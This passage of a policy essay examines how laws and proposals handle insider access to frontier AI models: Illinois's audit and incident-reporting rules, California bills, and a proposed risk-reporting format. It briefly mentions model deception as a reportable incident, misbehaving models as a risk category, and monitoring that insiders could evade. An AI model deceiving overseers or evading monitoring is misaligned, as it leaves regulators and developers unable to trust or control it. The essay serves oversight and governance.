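Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one enacted, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The audit report must assess the developer's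 internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Those rules would allow most of the access audit at Larkmoor, although a ban on notes would make it hard to track 59 sessions. More seriously, the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. If the framework promised only a yearly review of permissions, the developer could pass with ex-employees' accounts still open ten months after they left.

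The reporting duty has a gap as well. The Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0538*, counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm and some cases of deception by a model. A company might therefore not have to report that an employee had stolen the weights if the theft had not yet hurt anyone.

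TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected during the debate that the audits would require private firms to make highly subjective judgements. The objection is reasonable for judging whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, but it applies much less to checking whether an engineer could still log in three months after leaving.

Accounts also differ on what state officials will receive. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they get the full audit report, while Hunton's summary and the engrossed text describe redacted copies. If a developer can redact the findings about its own access controls, the attorney general will need another way to learn about them.

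California legislators have considered rules for AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Both bills mainly covered who may evaluate an AI system and barely addressed which employees may access it. The White House Accord also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

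### Reporting insider risks to regulators

The laws let developers decide most of what they say about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that would satisfy requirements in California, New York and the EU. It points out that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

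The format proposed by Maheshwari and colleagues treats misbehaving models and malicious employees as separate dangers. For each, the developer would cover means, motive and opportunity, the three headings METR used in its Frontier Risk Report. Access controls are evidence about opportunity, and Maheshwari and colleagues consider that evidence strongest when the company regularly lets testers attack the controls. A small example of such evidence would be an auditor's failed attempt to copy a dummy file.

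The developer would report every three months, and within 14 days if something undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe. A routine report could be short, with updated counts of security incidents and of people with access. If the number of people who can copy the weights rose from 20 to 60 in one quarter, a regulator would know to ask why. The developer would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out.

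Information about employees would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring system could help an insider avoid it. The public would then have to trust that someone at the regulator reads and understands the annex. A public summary of how many controls the company tested, and how many failed, would give outsiders some evidence of how well the controls work without revealing which ones are weak.

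A regulator that held annexes from five developers would have a guide to the weak points of all five. The engrossed Illinois bill requires officials to restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", which applies the principle of least privilege to the regulator. The state would also need to log access to those reports and have someone other than the log's administrators check it.
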